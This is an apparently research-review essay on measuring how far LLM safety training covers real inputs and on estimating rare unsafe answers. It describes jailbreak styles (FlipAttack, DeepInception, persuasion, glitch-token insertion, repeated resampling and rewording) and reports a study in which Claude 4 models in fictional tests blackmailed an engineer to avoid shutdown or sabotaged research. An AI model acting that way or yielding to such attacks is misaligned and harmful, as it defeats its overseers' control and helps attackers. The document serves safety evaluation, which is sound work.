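Fine-tuning may barely change the embeddings. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026) compared the numbers that two small models use to score tokens, before and after fine-tuning. For each of the 30 main directions in which those numbers vary, it listed the 20 highest-scoring tokens. The lists stayed the same in Gemma-2-2B, but in Qwen2.5-1.5B some changed from brackets and punctuation to words in several languages.

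Gemma must therefore have learned to follow instructions mostly through other parts of the network, which process all tokens. Refusals could carry over through those parts to tokens that never occurred in the safety data. The comparison doesn't show that they do, and it covers fine-tuning as a whole, not just safety training.

### Odd answers and unsafe answers

Most failures on glitch tokens are harmless in themselves. Li and colleagues sorted the wrong answers into types such as spelling mistakes, random characters and repetition of the question. Random characters made up 72% of GPT-4's wrong answers on the repetition task. They also report that an early OpenAI model answered a string of punctuation with an insult, but one case is too few to estimate how often this happens.

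Tang and colleagues provide stronger evidence. Following their earlier *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (2026), they inserted glitch tokens into 1,000 harmful requests for each model. The models gave unsafe answers to 23.4% of these requests before the repair and 6.1% after it. The repair doesn't change the text of the requests, so the way the models received the inserted strings evidently made a large difference.

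The 6.1% is less certain than the drop. Another language model judged the answers, and it agreed with human judges 93% of the time, so it could have misjudged about as many answers as it found unsafe. Because the researchers added the glitch tokens on purpose, neither figure is a failure rate for ordinary use, where harmful requests would seldom contain them, though an attacker can add them.

The result is still relevant to untested gaps in safety data. A model can fail to refuse a familiar harmful request because something unfamiliar appears next to it. An experiment on tokens could help show how far this applies to unfamiliar text that the model does understand.

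### A test on an open safety dataset

The experiment needs a model with public pretraining data and a public safety dataset. The Allen Institute for AI has released both, so a researcher could fine-tune an OLMo model on the three Tülu 3 safety sources and count how often each token appears in the data for each stage. The researcher would then study tokens that are reasonably common in pretraining but absent from the safety prompts. They would need to leave out undertrained tokens or test them separately, because the model's confusion about a word could look like a change in refusals.

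The first part checks the Good–Turing estimate. The researcher splits the safety prompts at random into two halves and finds the tokens that occur in only one prompt of the first half. If the first half has 50,000 prompts, and 2,500 of them contain a total of 4,000 such tokens, the estimate is 2,500/50,000, so about 5% of further prompts from the same source should contain at least one new token. Counting the tokens instead would give 8%, which is too high because, as fuzzing researchers found, one input can contain several new things.

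The researcher checks the 5% estimate by counting how many prompts in the second half of the safety data contain a token that the first half lacks, then makes the same count in a sample of real users' prompts. If 20% of the users' prompts contain such a token, the difference of 15 percentage points comes from the way the developers made the dataset.

The second part tests whether the model refuses harmful requests less often when they contain unseen tokens. Prompts with unseen tokens will often be in other languages or about other subjects, so the researcher needs pairs of harmful requests that are as alike as possible. Two requests could differ only in the name of a town, with one name made up of tokens that occur in the safety data and the other containing a token that doesn't. The names should be about equally common in the pretraining data. About 600 requests in each group give an 80%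 chance of detecting a rise in unsafe answers from 2% to 5%. Harmless requests with the same names would show whether unseen tokens also make the model refuse requests it should answer.

If the rates are equal, the researcher can conclude that an unfamiliar token alone does little damage. The result wouldn't apply to kinds of input defined in other ways. A Base64 message, for example, consists of ordinary letters and digits, so the safety data may contain all of its tokens without containing any encoded messages.

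Published studies have done parts of this. Land and Bartolo compared OLMo's embeddings with the actual token counts in its training data. Li and colleagues counted glitch tokens in chatbot training data, which is the closest to counting the tokens missing from a safety dataset. Neither study made that count or compared refusals with and without the missing tokens. Tang and colleagues measured unsafe answers, but they chose the inserted tokens because the models mishandled them, regardless of whether the safety data contained them.

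## Whether inputs outside the safety data are the ones that go wrong

Suppose the developer in the running example tests the finished chatbot on the kinds of prompt its safety data covers and finds one unsafe answer per thousand. The uncovered mass is 0.12, so by the failure-rate formula from the first section, the overall failure rate is between about 0.0009 and 0.121. Where it falls in that range depends on how much more often the model fails on uncovered kinds than on covered ones. If r is the ratio of the two failure rates and U is the uncovered mass, the formula becomes

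overall failure rate = failure rate on covered kinds × (1 + U × (r − 1)).

| Ratio r | Failure rate on uncovered kinds | Overall failure rate | Share of failures from uncovered kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0010 | 12% |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.0021 | 58% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.0129 | 93% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.1209 | 99% |

Uncovered kinds of input cause most of the failures only if r is above about 7, and at r = 1 the uncovered mass does not affect risk.

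Comparing the two failure rates directly can mislead, because developers write safety examples mainly about dangerous subjects. In the toy chatbot, the safety data covers fraud in English but not everyday questions in Spanish. The model will rarely answer a question about the weather unsafely in any language, so r could be below 1 even if the safety training greatly reduced failures. To measure the effect of the missing examples, the developer has to compare harmful requests that the safety data covers with similar harmful requests that it doesn't.

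### Facts that appear once in the training data

Coverage has a proven link to failure for one type of error, invented facts, such as a wrong birthday for a real person. Kalai and Vempala (2024) proved the link in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* for calibrated models, which are roughly those that produce each type of statement as often as it occurs in their training text. Pretraining tends to make models calibrated.

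Suppose that 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are about people whose birthdays appear there only once. The Good–Turing estimate is then that about 20% of further birthday statements from the same source would be about people whose birthdays the training text never gave. A calibrated model will produce statements about such people at about the same rate. It can only guess their birthdays, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. So about 20% of its birthday statements will be false, even if everything in the training text was true.

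*Why Language Models Hallucinate* extends the result to models that answer questions and can also say "I don't know". With probability at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here s is the number of questions whose answer appears exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples N. E is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, and δ measures how far the model is from calibrated. With s = 0.2, a billion examples, 364 wrong dates per question and perfect calibration, the error rate is at least 0.189. With only 10,000 examples and the other values unchanged, the third term alone is 0.90, so the bound is negative and gives no information about the error rate.

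The paper also proves that some training method produces a calibrated model with an error rate of at most about 0.200 in the billion-example case. So the share of facts seen once almost exactly determines the lowest error rate a calibrated model can reach. A model can make fewer errors by giving up calibration and answering "I don't know" instead of guessing, which further training can teach it to do.

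The original proof assumes that, given the training data, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true, an assumption Das and Srivastava (2026) state in *Innovation*. They show that under this assumption, a model that produces statements absent from its training data will, with high probability, sometimes invent facts.

### Why a refusal is unlike a birthday

Kalai and Vempala distinguish arbitrary facts, such as a person's birthday, from systematic ones, such as 572 being less than 120,523, which a model can get right by learning a rule. They find no statistical reason for a model to make mistakes on systematic facts. Refusals are closer to systematic facts, because whether a request is harmful usually follows from what it asks for. A model can learn a good deal about refusing to help with cheque fraud from an example of refusing to help with credit card fraud.

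Refusals also differ in that the same response is safe for every harmful request. A model that refused everything would be useless, but it would never fail on a kind of harmful request that its safety training didn't cover. An uncovered mass of 0.12 is therefore compatible with no failures, and no lower bound like the theorem's applies.

There is no comparable upper bound either. A model can memorise a birthday it has seen many times, but can still fail on a familiar kind of harmful request if it has learned the rule badly. Even factual errors can have other causes. Kalai and Vempala point out that the titles of published articles usually appear many times in training data, so their theorem does not explain why models invent references, which is among the best-known errors that language models make.

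Some of the knowledge a model needs for safety is like a birthday, in that it can't be inferred from other facts. If drug dealers adopt an ordinary word as a code name, a model can't infer that a request containing it is about drugs unless its training data included that use of the word. But this is mostly a gap in the model's general knowledge, like the undertrained tokens in the previous section. For most harmful requests, how far refusals carry over has to be measured by experiment.

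### Training that carried over to different situations

In fictional test scenarios, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes acted badly to achieve a goal or avoid being shut down, for instance by blackmailing an engineer. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, think gaps in safety training were largely responsible. The vast majority of the data meant to teach good behaviour was ordinary chat, with no examples of a model using tools as an agent. They suggest the model fell back on what pretraining had taught it about how AIs behave in stories. In one test, it misbehaved considerably more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Anthropic's repair improved behaviour in situations well beyond the examples used to train it.

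The researchers first tried to cover the missing inputs directly by training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 scenarios very similar to the tests, each with an answer in which the AI behaved well. The average rate of misbehaviour across three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22% to 15%. When the answers explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%, and training on nearly three times as much of this data reduced it to about 1%.

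Three million tokens of a different kind of data matched the result of about 85 million tokens of near-copies of the tests. In these conversations the user, not the AI, faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice. The model trained on them also did better on a broader automated audit of its behaviour.

Measuring coverage would have suggested the opposite, because almost any rule for sorting inputs would put the near-copies closer to the tests than the advice. The quality of the answers mattered more than this closeness. In the last step of preparing the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave. Without that step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19% instead of about 1%. Both versions used the same prompts, so any coverage measure based on prompts would have given them the same score.

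Variety in the prompts still helped. When the researchers added tool descriptions to ordinary reinforcement learning chat prompts, misbehaviour on the tests fell faster, even though the tools were of no use for the requests. This suggests that a developer can sometimes reduce a gap in format with little work, without writing examples of every task an agent might do.

These results come from one company's models on a few types of scenario, and Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out bad behaviour in other scenarios. Anthropic did train Claude Sonnet 4.5 on near-copies of the tests, and it almost never blackmailed anyone in them, but it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.

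Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), from the same company, gave a more pessimistic assessment in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This judgement is general, so it is hard to compare with the percentages above, but the two accounts are compatible. Some training data affects behaviour well beyond the contexts it covers, but a developer can't assume that a particular dataset will.

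The training method also affects how far refusals carry over. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of training on the same 100 harmful requests and their jailbreak versions. In ordinary fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate refusals prepared in advance. In on-policy consistency training, the model writes its own answer to the jailbreak, and a frozen copy that sees only the plain request scores each token of that answer. The model then learns to answer the jailbreak as the copy would answer the plain request.

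They tested the models on 100 other harmful requests, using an attacking model trained separately against each one. Models trained with their method resisted about 99% of the attacks, and models trained with ordinary fine-tuning resisted 87% on average. (These figures come from the abstract. The introduction instead gives 87% as the share of attacks that succeeded against ordinary fine-tuning, which would make the difference much larger.) By the abstract's figures, models trained on the same prompts differed by a factor of about 13 in how often they failed on new requests.

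### New requests and new disguises

How well refusals carry over to a new prompt also depends on what is new about it. In *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an open model, OLMoE, against three styles of jailbreak. FlipAttack reverses the text of a request, DeepInception hides the request inside layers of fiction, and the third uses persuasion. They then tested the model on harmful requests from a separate benchmark. The table shows the share of answers that were harmless.

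| Jailbreak style in the training data | Tested with FlipAttack | Tested with DeepInception | Tested with persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22% | 25% | 20% |
| FlipAttack | 100% | 30% | 18% |
| DeepInception | 44% | 99% | 22% |
| Persuasion | 55% | 54% | 96% |
| All three | 99% | 97% | 87% |

Every request in the test was new to the model. After training on a single style, the model failed on at most 4% of new requests in that style, but on 45% to 82% of requests in the other two. Its average failure rate on the unfamiliar styles was 63%, only moderately lower than the original model's 78%. Training a larger Qwen model against persuasion gave it essentially no protection against the other two styles.

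For OLMoE, an estimate of coverage should define kinds of input by jailbreak style and not by topic alone. The model usually handled requests on new topics well when the jailbreak style was familiar, but it failed nearly 40 times as often on styles outside its safety training as on styles the training covered. An estimate based only on topic would have counted the new-topic requests as uncovered and missed the difference between styles, which mattered most.

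The last row shows only that the training carried over to new requests, because the mixed training included all three attack styles in the test. Liang and colleagues nevertheless describe these results as generalising to attack strategies absent from the training data. They also tried jailbreaks spread over several messages, which the training hadn't included. OLMoE gave harmless answers to 68% of these and Qwen to 76%, which is fairly good for an unfamiliar format, but the models still failed on roughly a quarter to a third of the attacks.

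Ordinary safety training may carry over differently, because this method retrains only the experts in each model that become unusually active during successful jailbreaks.

### The same safety data, different failures

All the comparisons so far changed the data or the training method. The October 2026 study of jailbreaks by Chang and colleagues kept both fixed and changed the model that received the safety training. They started with small models of one billion parameters that other researchers had pretrained on 25 mixes of text, using three random seeds for each mix. Chang and colleagues gave every model the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples, which produced 150 models.

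Each model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, which gave a rate at which it failed to refuse each prompt. These rates were then correlated between pairs of models, with a correction for the chance variation from having only 20 answers. A correlation of 1 would mean that the same prompts were relatively hard for both models to refuse.

| What the two models have in common | Correlation | Chance that a prompt which nearly always breaks one model also nearly always breaks the other |
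|---|---|---|
| Safety data, pretraining text and pretraining run | 0.984 | 75% |
| Safety data and pretraining text | 0.811 | 61% |
| Safety data only | 0.779 | 59% |

("Nearly always" means at least nine times in ten.)

All 150 models had the same safety data, so they have the same uncovered mass for any deployment distribution and any rule for sorting inputs. Differences in coverage can't explain why they failed on different prompts. Those differences in failures came mostly from the pretraining run, and changing the pretraining text as well added little.

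Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice with the same settings, text and seed. After safety training, models from different copies of that run correlated at only 0.844. Tiny differences in how the hardware calculates seem to be enough to change which jailbreaks work.

The models also differed in how often they failed to refuse. Corrected for the judge model's errors, the average non-refusal rate ranged from about 25% for one pretraining mix to 35% for another. The pretraining mix explained roughly half of the variation between models, though with a wide margin of error (12% to 70%).

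A correlation of 0.811 is high, and complete reversals were rare. For two models from different runs on the same text, only about seven of the 3,212 prompts broke one model at least nine times in ten and the other at most one time in ten. One model's failures therefore help predict where another might fail. But the jailbreak template that worked best on one model was also the best on a model from another run only 27% of the time, so a developer who pretrains a model again has to repeat the tests.

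### Replacing the safety data

In a further experiment, Chang and colleagues kept the pretrained models but replaced the 110,800 Tülu 3 safety examples used in fine-tuning with the same number from other public datasets. Both sets contained 52,123 refusals of harmful prompts. The team then compared pairs of models that shared a pretraining run but had different safety data.

These pairs correlated at 0.558 on average, compared with 0.811 for models from different runs with the same safety data. The choice of safety data therefore had a larger effect than the choice of run on which prompts failed, and Chang and colleagues limit their claim about the importance of the run to models with the same safety training. The correlation differed greatly between the two sources of test prompts.

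| What differs between the two models | WildJailbreak prompts | HarmBench human-written jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Only the pretraining run | 0.854 | 0.773 |
| Only the safety data | 0.390 | 0.821 |

The WildJailbreak prompts in the Tülu 3 data resemble the WildJailbreak test prompts because the same project produced both. Removing these training prompts from fine-tuning greatly changed which of the test prompts the models refused. Replacing all the safety data had slightly less effect on which human-written jailbreaks the models refused than a new pretraining run did.

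This is fairly good evidence that safety training examples strongly influence whether the model refuses similar prompts. For less similar prompts, the choice between two broad safety datasets may hardly matter. If so, a developer who finds that a human-written jailbreak is missing from the safety data learns little about whether the model will refuse it.

Coverage didn't predict the amount of failure, however. The average rate of non-refusal fell from 49% to 25% when the Tülu 3 safety data was replaced, although Chang and colleagues had expected it to rise. Some of that fall probably comes from the automated judge, which often mistook refusals for compliance. When people checked samples of the answers the judge had marked as non-refusals, they agreed with 53% of the labels for models trained on the Tülu 3 data and 76% for models trained on the replacement. Multiplying the rates by these shares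 gives about 26% and 19%, so the real fall may be much smaller, but there is still no sign of the expected rise.

The average combines both sources of test prompts, so it doesn't show that the models became better at refusing the WildJailbreak prompts. The two datasets also differed in their answers, since the Tülu 3 data contained 225 harmful ones and the replacement none. Some of the removed prompts still appeared in the later preference stage, which Chang and colleagues left unchanged. The main comparison used just three pretrained models and one replacement dataset, so other datasets might give a different result. Still, a developer choosing between these two datasets by their coverage of WildJailbreak-style prompts would probably have chosen the one that left the model easier to jailbreak.

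## When an attacker chooses the input, and how to measure rare failures directly

The failure-rate formula weights each kind of input by how often users send it, but an attacker can deliberately choose inputs that users rarely send. A small uncovered mass therefore means that ordinary users rarely send inputs the safety training didn't cover, but it is weak evidence that the model can withstand someone looking for a weakness.

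### How far the deployment distribution constrains an attacker

Let P(x) be the probability of input x in deployment and Q(x) the probability that the attacker sends it. Suppose no input is more than κ times as likely to come from the attacker as from ordinary traffic, so that Q(x) ≤ κ × P(x) for every x. Adding this up over all uncovered inputs gives

attacker's chance of sending an uncovered input ≤ κ × uncovered mass.

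With an uncovered mass of one in a million and κ = 1,000, the attacker's chance is at most one in a thousand. With κ at a million or more, the bound is 1 or higher, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1.

Attackers can easily reach such values. In the toy chatbot, kind E makes up 4% of ordinary traffic, so a fraudster who sends only kind E has a κ of 1/0.04, or 25. If a kind of input has a deployment probability of one in a billion, someone who sends only that kind has a κ of a billion. An attacker doesn't need to send many prompts, either. If one person sends ten of the ten million prompts a service receives in a day, all ten could be uncovered, and the uncovered mass could still be only one in a million.

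The bound helps only when something outside the attacker's control keeps κ small. That might be true if the attacker could only influence who uses a service, for instance by advertising it to a certain group, but not if the attacker can type their own prompts.

An attacker with no idea where to look, drawing prompts at random from ordinary traffic, would need a million on average to hit an uncovered one. But attackers usually have some idea where to look, such as an unusual format or language, and the deployment distribution doesn't reflect that knowledge. They also want an unsafe answer, and a covered request that produces one serves them as well as an uncovered request would.

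### Trying again and again

If a failure has a probability of 10^-6 on each independent try, the probability of at least one failure in a million tries is

1 − (1 − 10^-6)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.63.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use the same numbers in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* to show why rare failures matter, but their approximation gives a probability of 1, which is actually the average number of failures in a million tries. Some runs of a million tries contain two or more failures, and about 37% contain none. A 95% chance of at least one failure requires about three million tries.

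Two models can have the same failure rate over ordinary prompts for different reasons. Whether repetition helps an attacker depends on whether the randomness is in the choice of prompt or in the model's answer.

| Chance of at least one unsafe answer | Model that always fails on one prompt in a million | Model that fails on one answer in a million to every prompt |
|---|---|---|
| One random prompt, sent once | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
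| A million random prompts, each sent once | 63% | 63% |
| One random prompt, sent a million times | 0.000001 | 63% |
| The attacker's best prompt, sent once | 100% | 0.000001 |

The first model is far more dangerous if an attacker can work out which prompts fail. An attacker has nothing to find in the second, but anyone who keeps resending a request will probably succeed eventually. A developer can slow them down by suspending accounts after repeated harmful requests.

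Attackers choose the prompts, but they don't control the random sampling that produces the answer unless they run their own copy of the model. A failure probability measured for one fixed prompt therefore applies to anyone who sends that prompt at the same model settings, while an average over many prompts applies only to people who choose prompts the way the sample was chosen.

### Small error sets in many dimensions

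An attacker needs to find a failure, and research on image classifiers suggests that rare failures can be close to almost every input. An image can be described by one number for each colour of each pixel, so a 32 by 32 pixel image in three colours is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. Researchers noticed that tiny, deliberate changes to an image could make an accurate classifier fail, and they call the altered images adversarial examples.

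Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied this on an artificial task where they knew the right answer for every input. They trained a network to tell points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a surrounding sphere of radius 1.3, both in 500 dimensions. After training on 50 million points, the network made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. But a search that moved along the inner sphere found mistakes at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points. That is very close for this space, where the nearest two of 10,000 random points on the sphere were 1.25 apart.

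They also proved an upper limit on the average distance to the nearest error that holds for every classifier. It is roughly

z/√d,

where d is the number of dimensions and z is the number of standard deviations that a bell-curve variable exceeds with a probability equal to the error rate. For an error rate of 1%, z is 2.33, so in 500 dimensions the limit is about 0.10. For an error rate of one in a million, z is 4.75 and the limit is about 0.21. Making errors 10,000 times rarer only doubles the distance an attacker may have to travel.

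Nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies close to its equator. Suppose a classifier's errors all fall in a cap around the north pole, which keeps them as far as possible from the other points on the sphere. To hold 1% of the surface, the cap has to reach almost to the equator, so most points lie just outside it. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) proves a similar result for classes of any shape, provided they take up enough of the sphere.

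These proofs require inputs spread evenly over a sphere and an error rate above zero. When Gilmer and colleagues gave a simpler network unlimited training data, it learned the task perfectly. With a million training points, it had errors that a search could find, even though they estimated its error rate at about 10^-20 (a figure caption in the paper gives 10^-11). They also couldn't find errors when they trained the original network on inputs with fewer than 100 dimensions.

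Real images are not spread evenly. In a dataset of handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues built a set containing 1% of the images, whose average distance from the others was 6.59. An ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate had errors at an average distance of 1.3. So the geometry of these images doesn't force errors to be that close, and better training could in principle move them further away.

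Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, brought the argument closer to real images by adding random noise to them. If a classifier's errors lie beyond a flat boundary, the distance from the clean image to the nearest error is z times the size of the noise in each dimension, where z depends on the error rate. For an error rate of 1%, z is about 2.33, so noise of 0.1 gives a distance of 0.23. In 3,072 dimensions, a typical noisy image is about 5.54 from the clean image, more than 20 times as far as the nearest error. The networks they tested on two image collections approximately followed this relationship, although their boundaries aren't flat.

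For every model, Ford and colleagues prove only a limit on the distance from a typical *noisy* image to the nearest error, assuming bell-curve noise that never changes the right answer. The evidence for clean images is experimental. A network that other researchers had trained against adversarial examples departed most from the flat-boundary prediction, with errors further away than predicted.

*When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) gives another reason for caution. On a controlled visual task, adversarial errors fell by 90% when the altered inputs had to remain realistic examples of the data, and most of the remaining errors were on genuinely difficult cases. A recent theoretical text, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), treats the sphere results as a warning about geometry rather than proof that robust image recognition is impossible.

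None of these theorems applies directly to prompts. Text consists of separate tokens, so an attacker can't change a word by 0.01, and there is no standard distance between two prompts. But for prompts too, measuring the share of inputs on which a model fails may not reveal how much effort it takes to find one of them.

### A version of the argument for language models

In *Mission Impossible*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) apply this geometry to a language model's answers instead of its prompts. They divide a prompt into a concept (the information requested) and a query (the way of asking). The attacker keeps the harmful concept and changes only the query.

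For each concept, Su and colleagues list m possible answers, H of them harmful. Given a prompt, the model assigns each answer a probability, and these m probabilities form a point in a space of m − 1 dimensions. If the harmful answers have a combined probability of at least p, the point lies in the harmful zone and the prompt counts as a jailbreak. An attacker who sends such a prompt needs at most 1/p tries on average to get a harmful answer. Su and colleagues assume that the attacker can move the point a distance of up to ε towards the harmful zone by rewording the request.

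The attacker fails only if the model's starting point lies in the safe zone and more than ε from the harmful one. Let s be the share of the whole space that this out-of-reach region occupies. Training involves chance, so Su and colleagues treat the starting point as random. If it is nowhere in the region more than γ times as likely as it would be under an even spread, then

chance that a jailbreak exists ≥ 1 − γ × s.

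This is the likelihood-ratio bound from earlier in the section, with γ in place of κ. The share s is small for the same reason that most of a sphere is near its equator. Su and colleagues put it at no more than about 1 − Φ(a + ε√(m − 1)), where Φ(z) is the probability that a bell-curve variable is below z, and

a ≈ (H − 1 − (m − 1)p) / √((m − 1)p(1 − p)).

Suppose there are 101 possible answers, 20 of them harmful, with p = 0.1 and ε = 0.1. Then a is 3, the attacker's reach adds 1, and s is about 0.00003. With γ = 1, the probability that a jailbreak exists is at least 99.997%. With γ = 1,000, this lower bound is still about 97%.

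At γ = 32,000, however, the bound falls below zero and gives no information. Such a concentration is less extreme than it sounds in 100 dimensions, where making a shape 10% smaller in every direction cuts its volume by a factor of about 38,000. Safety training is meant to produce this kind of concentration. If it succeeded completely, every starting point would be out of reach, and γ would have to be large enough to make the bound useless. Su and colleagues call their theorem "Jailbreak is unavoidable", but it applies only to training that leaves models fairly spread out, and they don't measure γ for a real model.

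The theorem also relies heavily on two other assumptions. The first is that safety training makes harmful answers less likely but never removes them entirely. This is plausible for the models of that time, since Su and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers got harmful answers out of models just by changing how they sample words. The second is that the attacker can move the answers towards the harmful zone at all. The theorem assumes how far rewording can move them, but this has to be measured by experiment. The analysis also leaves out conversations with several messages.

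The same paper reports that changing the training objective lowered the average success rate of 11 attack methods from 42% to 37% on one benchmark and from 28% to 21% on another. Attacks still worked often, but training evidently affects how often they succeed, and a theorem about whether a jailbreak exists doesn't capture that effect.

### What a red team's finds can predict

Developers hire red teams to find weaknesses before attackers do, and a Good–Turing estimate based on their findings can be useful if one is clear about what it predicts. Suppose a team makes 5,000 attempts and gets 500 unsafe answers. It sorts these answers into 120 kinds of weakness, 40 of which appear exactly once.

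Dividing 40 by the 5,000 attempts gives 0.8%, the estimated chance that the team's next attempt reveals a new kind of weakness. Dividing by the 500 successes gives 8%, the estimated share of further successes that would be new. If the developer fixed all 120 kinds without changing anything else, the team's success rate should fall from 10% to about 0.8%. This estimate can help the developer decide whether to pay the same team for another month.

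All three figures are valid only if the team keeps drawing attempts from the same distribution, with the same people, methods and effort. Teams tend to learn from what works, which can make the estimate far too low, as adaptive bias does in fuzzing. Merging several teams' findings also changes the estimate, because a weakness that two teams each found once is no longer a singleton.

A new method is a bigger problem, because a team can't find a weakness to encoded requests until someone thinks of encoding them, however many role-play attempts it makes. The number of singletons can fall to zero while that weakness remains. In the experiment by Liang and colleagues, safety training on one style of jailbreak left OLMoE far more vulnerable to the other two styles than to the one used in training. A red team that knew only the style used in training would have found very little.

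A developer can roughly estimate this risk by treating each tester, instead of each attempt, as one draw. Suppose 20 testers work separately and nine of them find at least one weakness that nobody else found. Another tester of the same sort would then have about a 9/20, or 45%, chance of finding something new. This estimate accounts for differences in method among the testers, but not for a method that none of them would think of, or for an attacker with better tools and a year to work.

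### Estimating failures across many prompts

A developer can also estimate the failure rate directly, without estimating coverage. But rare failures seldom appear in a test of ordinary size. If a model fails on one prompt in ten million, a test on 10,000 prompts will almost certainly find no failures, and the 3/n rule then gives an upper bound of 0.0003, far above the true rate.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied an early, simplified version of the problem in which only the prompt is random. They used small models with one, two or four layers and drew each prompt's tokens independently from one of eight distributions, such as words from English text or pieces of Python code. The model always output its most likely next token, and the task was to estimate the probability that this would be a particular target token. The targets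 had probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5, which Wu and Hilton measured by running the model on about four billion prompts. They then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model.

Their most successful approach was importance sampling. It draws prompts from a different distribution, which makes the event much more common, and then corrects for the change. If the new distribution makes every prompt that triggers the event 100,000 times as likely, each hit counts as 1/100,000 of a hit. A sample of 1,000 prompts with 100 hits then gives an estimate of

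100 × (1/100,000) / 1,000 = 10^-6.

In practice, some prompts become more likely by a larger factor than others, so each hit needs its own correction. Wu and Hilton used the model's gradients, which show how small changes to a prompt affect the output, to move towards prompts that made the target token more likely.

Importance sampling works only if the search finds prompts that trigger the event. Another approach estimates the probability from the model's internal activity and needs no example of the event. One such method splits that activity into two parts, treats the parts as independent, and combines every observed first part with every observed second part. This turns 65,536 real observations into about four billion artificial ones. The method beat ordinary sampling but did worse than importance sampling.

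The second approach could still matter for failures that are hard to find. Wu and Hilton describe a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Finding an input that produces one particular code is practically impossible, but estimating the probability of that code is easy because the codes behave like random numbers. The main weakness of the experiments is that they don't closely resemble real use. People don't write prompts by choosing each word independently, and harmful behaviour usually takes more than one token.

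Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, worked with larger models and allowed both prompts and answers to vary. For each prompt, they measured the elicitation probability, which is the probability that the model's answer shows a given behaviour. They used the highest values in a small test to forecast the highest value among many more prompts from the same distribution.

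The forecast relies on a regular pattern in the tail. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the top 1% have elicitation probabilities above 10^-6 and the top 0.1% have probabilities above 10^-4. The size of the exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, when prompts become ten times as rare. If it shrinks by a third again with each further tenfold step, the next two values are 2.67 and 1.78. The model would then show the behaviour in about 1.7% of its answers to the worst of 100,000 prompts, even though the probability was tiny for every prompt in the test. Jones and colleagues fit this pattern to the ten highest values.

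They had another model write many requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances, then tested the forecasting method on them. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all test sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close. Underestimates, usually the worse error in a safety test, made up 34% of forecasts, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts.

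Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because that takes a single calculation. A model can give the same information in many other words, so the figures don't measure the probability of a harmful answer. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and checked them for keywords. In 75% of cases, they correctly forecast whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

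Ten values are also too few to fit a curve reliably, so the forecast depends on which prompts happen to be in the test. The most important limitation for security is that the test and deployment prompts must come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues studied attackers who don't adapt, and they acknowledge that real attackers may adjust their prompts to the model. A developer can use their forecast to predict that more prompts of the same kind will eventually cause trouble, but it doesn't cover an attacker who invents a better kind of prompt.

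### Estimating failures on a single prompt

Angell and colleagues hold the prompt fixed and ask how often the model's random choices lead to a harmful answer. They first showed why one answer per prompt isn't enough. They sent 313 plainly worded harmful requests to five open models, once with the model always choosing the most likely next token and then 10,000 times with random choices.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one try | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 tries |
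|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Another model judged the answers. If this judge wrongly marked one safe answer in 10,000 as harmful, about 63% of requests would appear to have at least one harmful answer even if the tested model had refused every time. The lower figures for Phi-4 and Olmo suggest that the judge's error rate was smaller than that, at least on their answers, but the figures in the right-hand column could still be well above the true share.

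To avoid generating 10,000 answers for every request, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling on the answers. They make an unsafe version of the model by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity (activation steering). They sample answers from this version and weight each one by the original model's probability of writing it divided by the unsafe version's. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling for the same accuracy. It could estimate probabilities of around 10^-4 from 500 answers, whereas 500 answers from the original model would contain no harmful one about 95% of the time.

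They then had a model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, with no attempt at deception. The rewording often changed the estimated probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one discriminatory request, Phi-4's probability rose from 5 × 10^-12 to 0.0015, and Qwen2.5-7B's rose from zero to 0.14. This is some of the best direct evidence that a risky prompt can be an ordinary rewording of a safe one, and it doesn't rely on any geometry. It also means that a developer can infer little about one wording from the failure probability of another.

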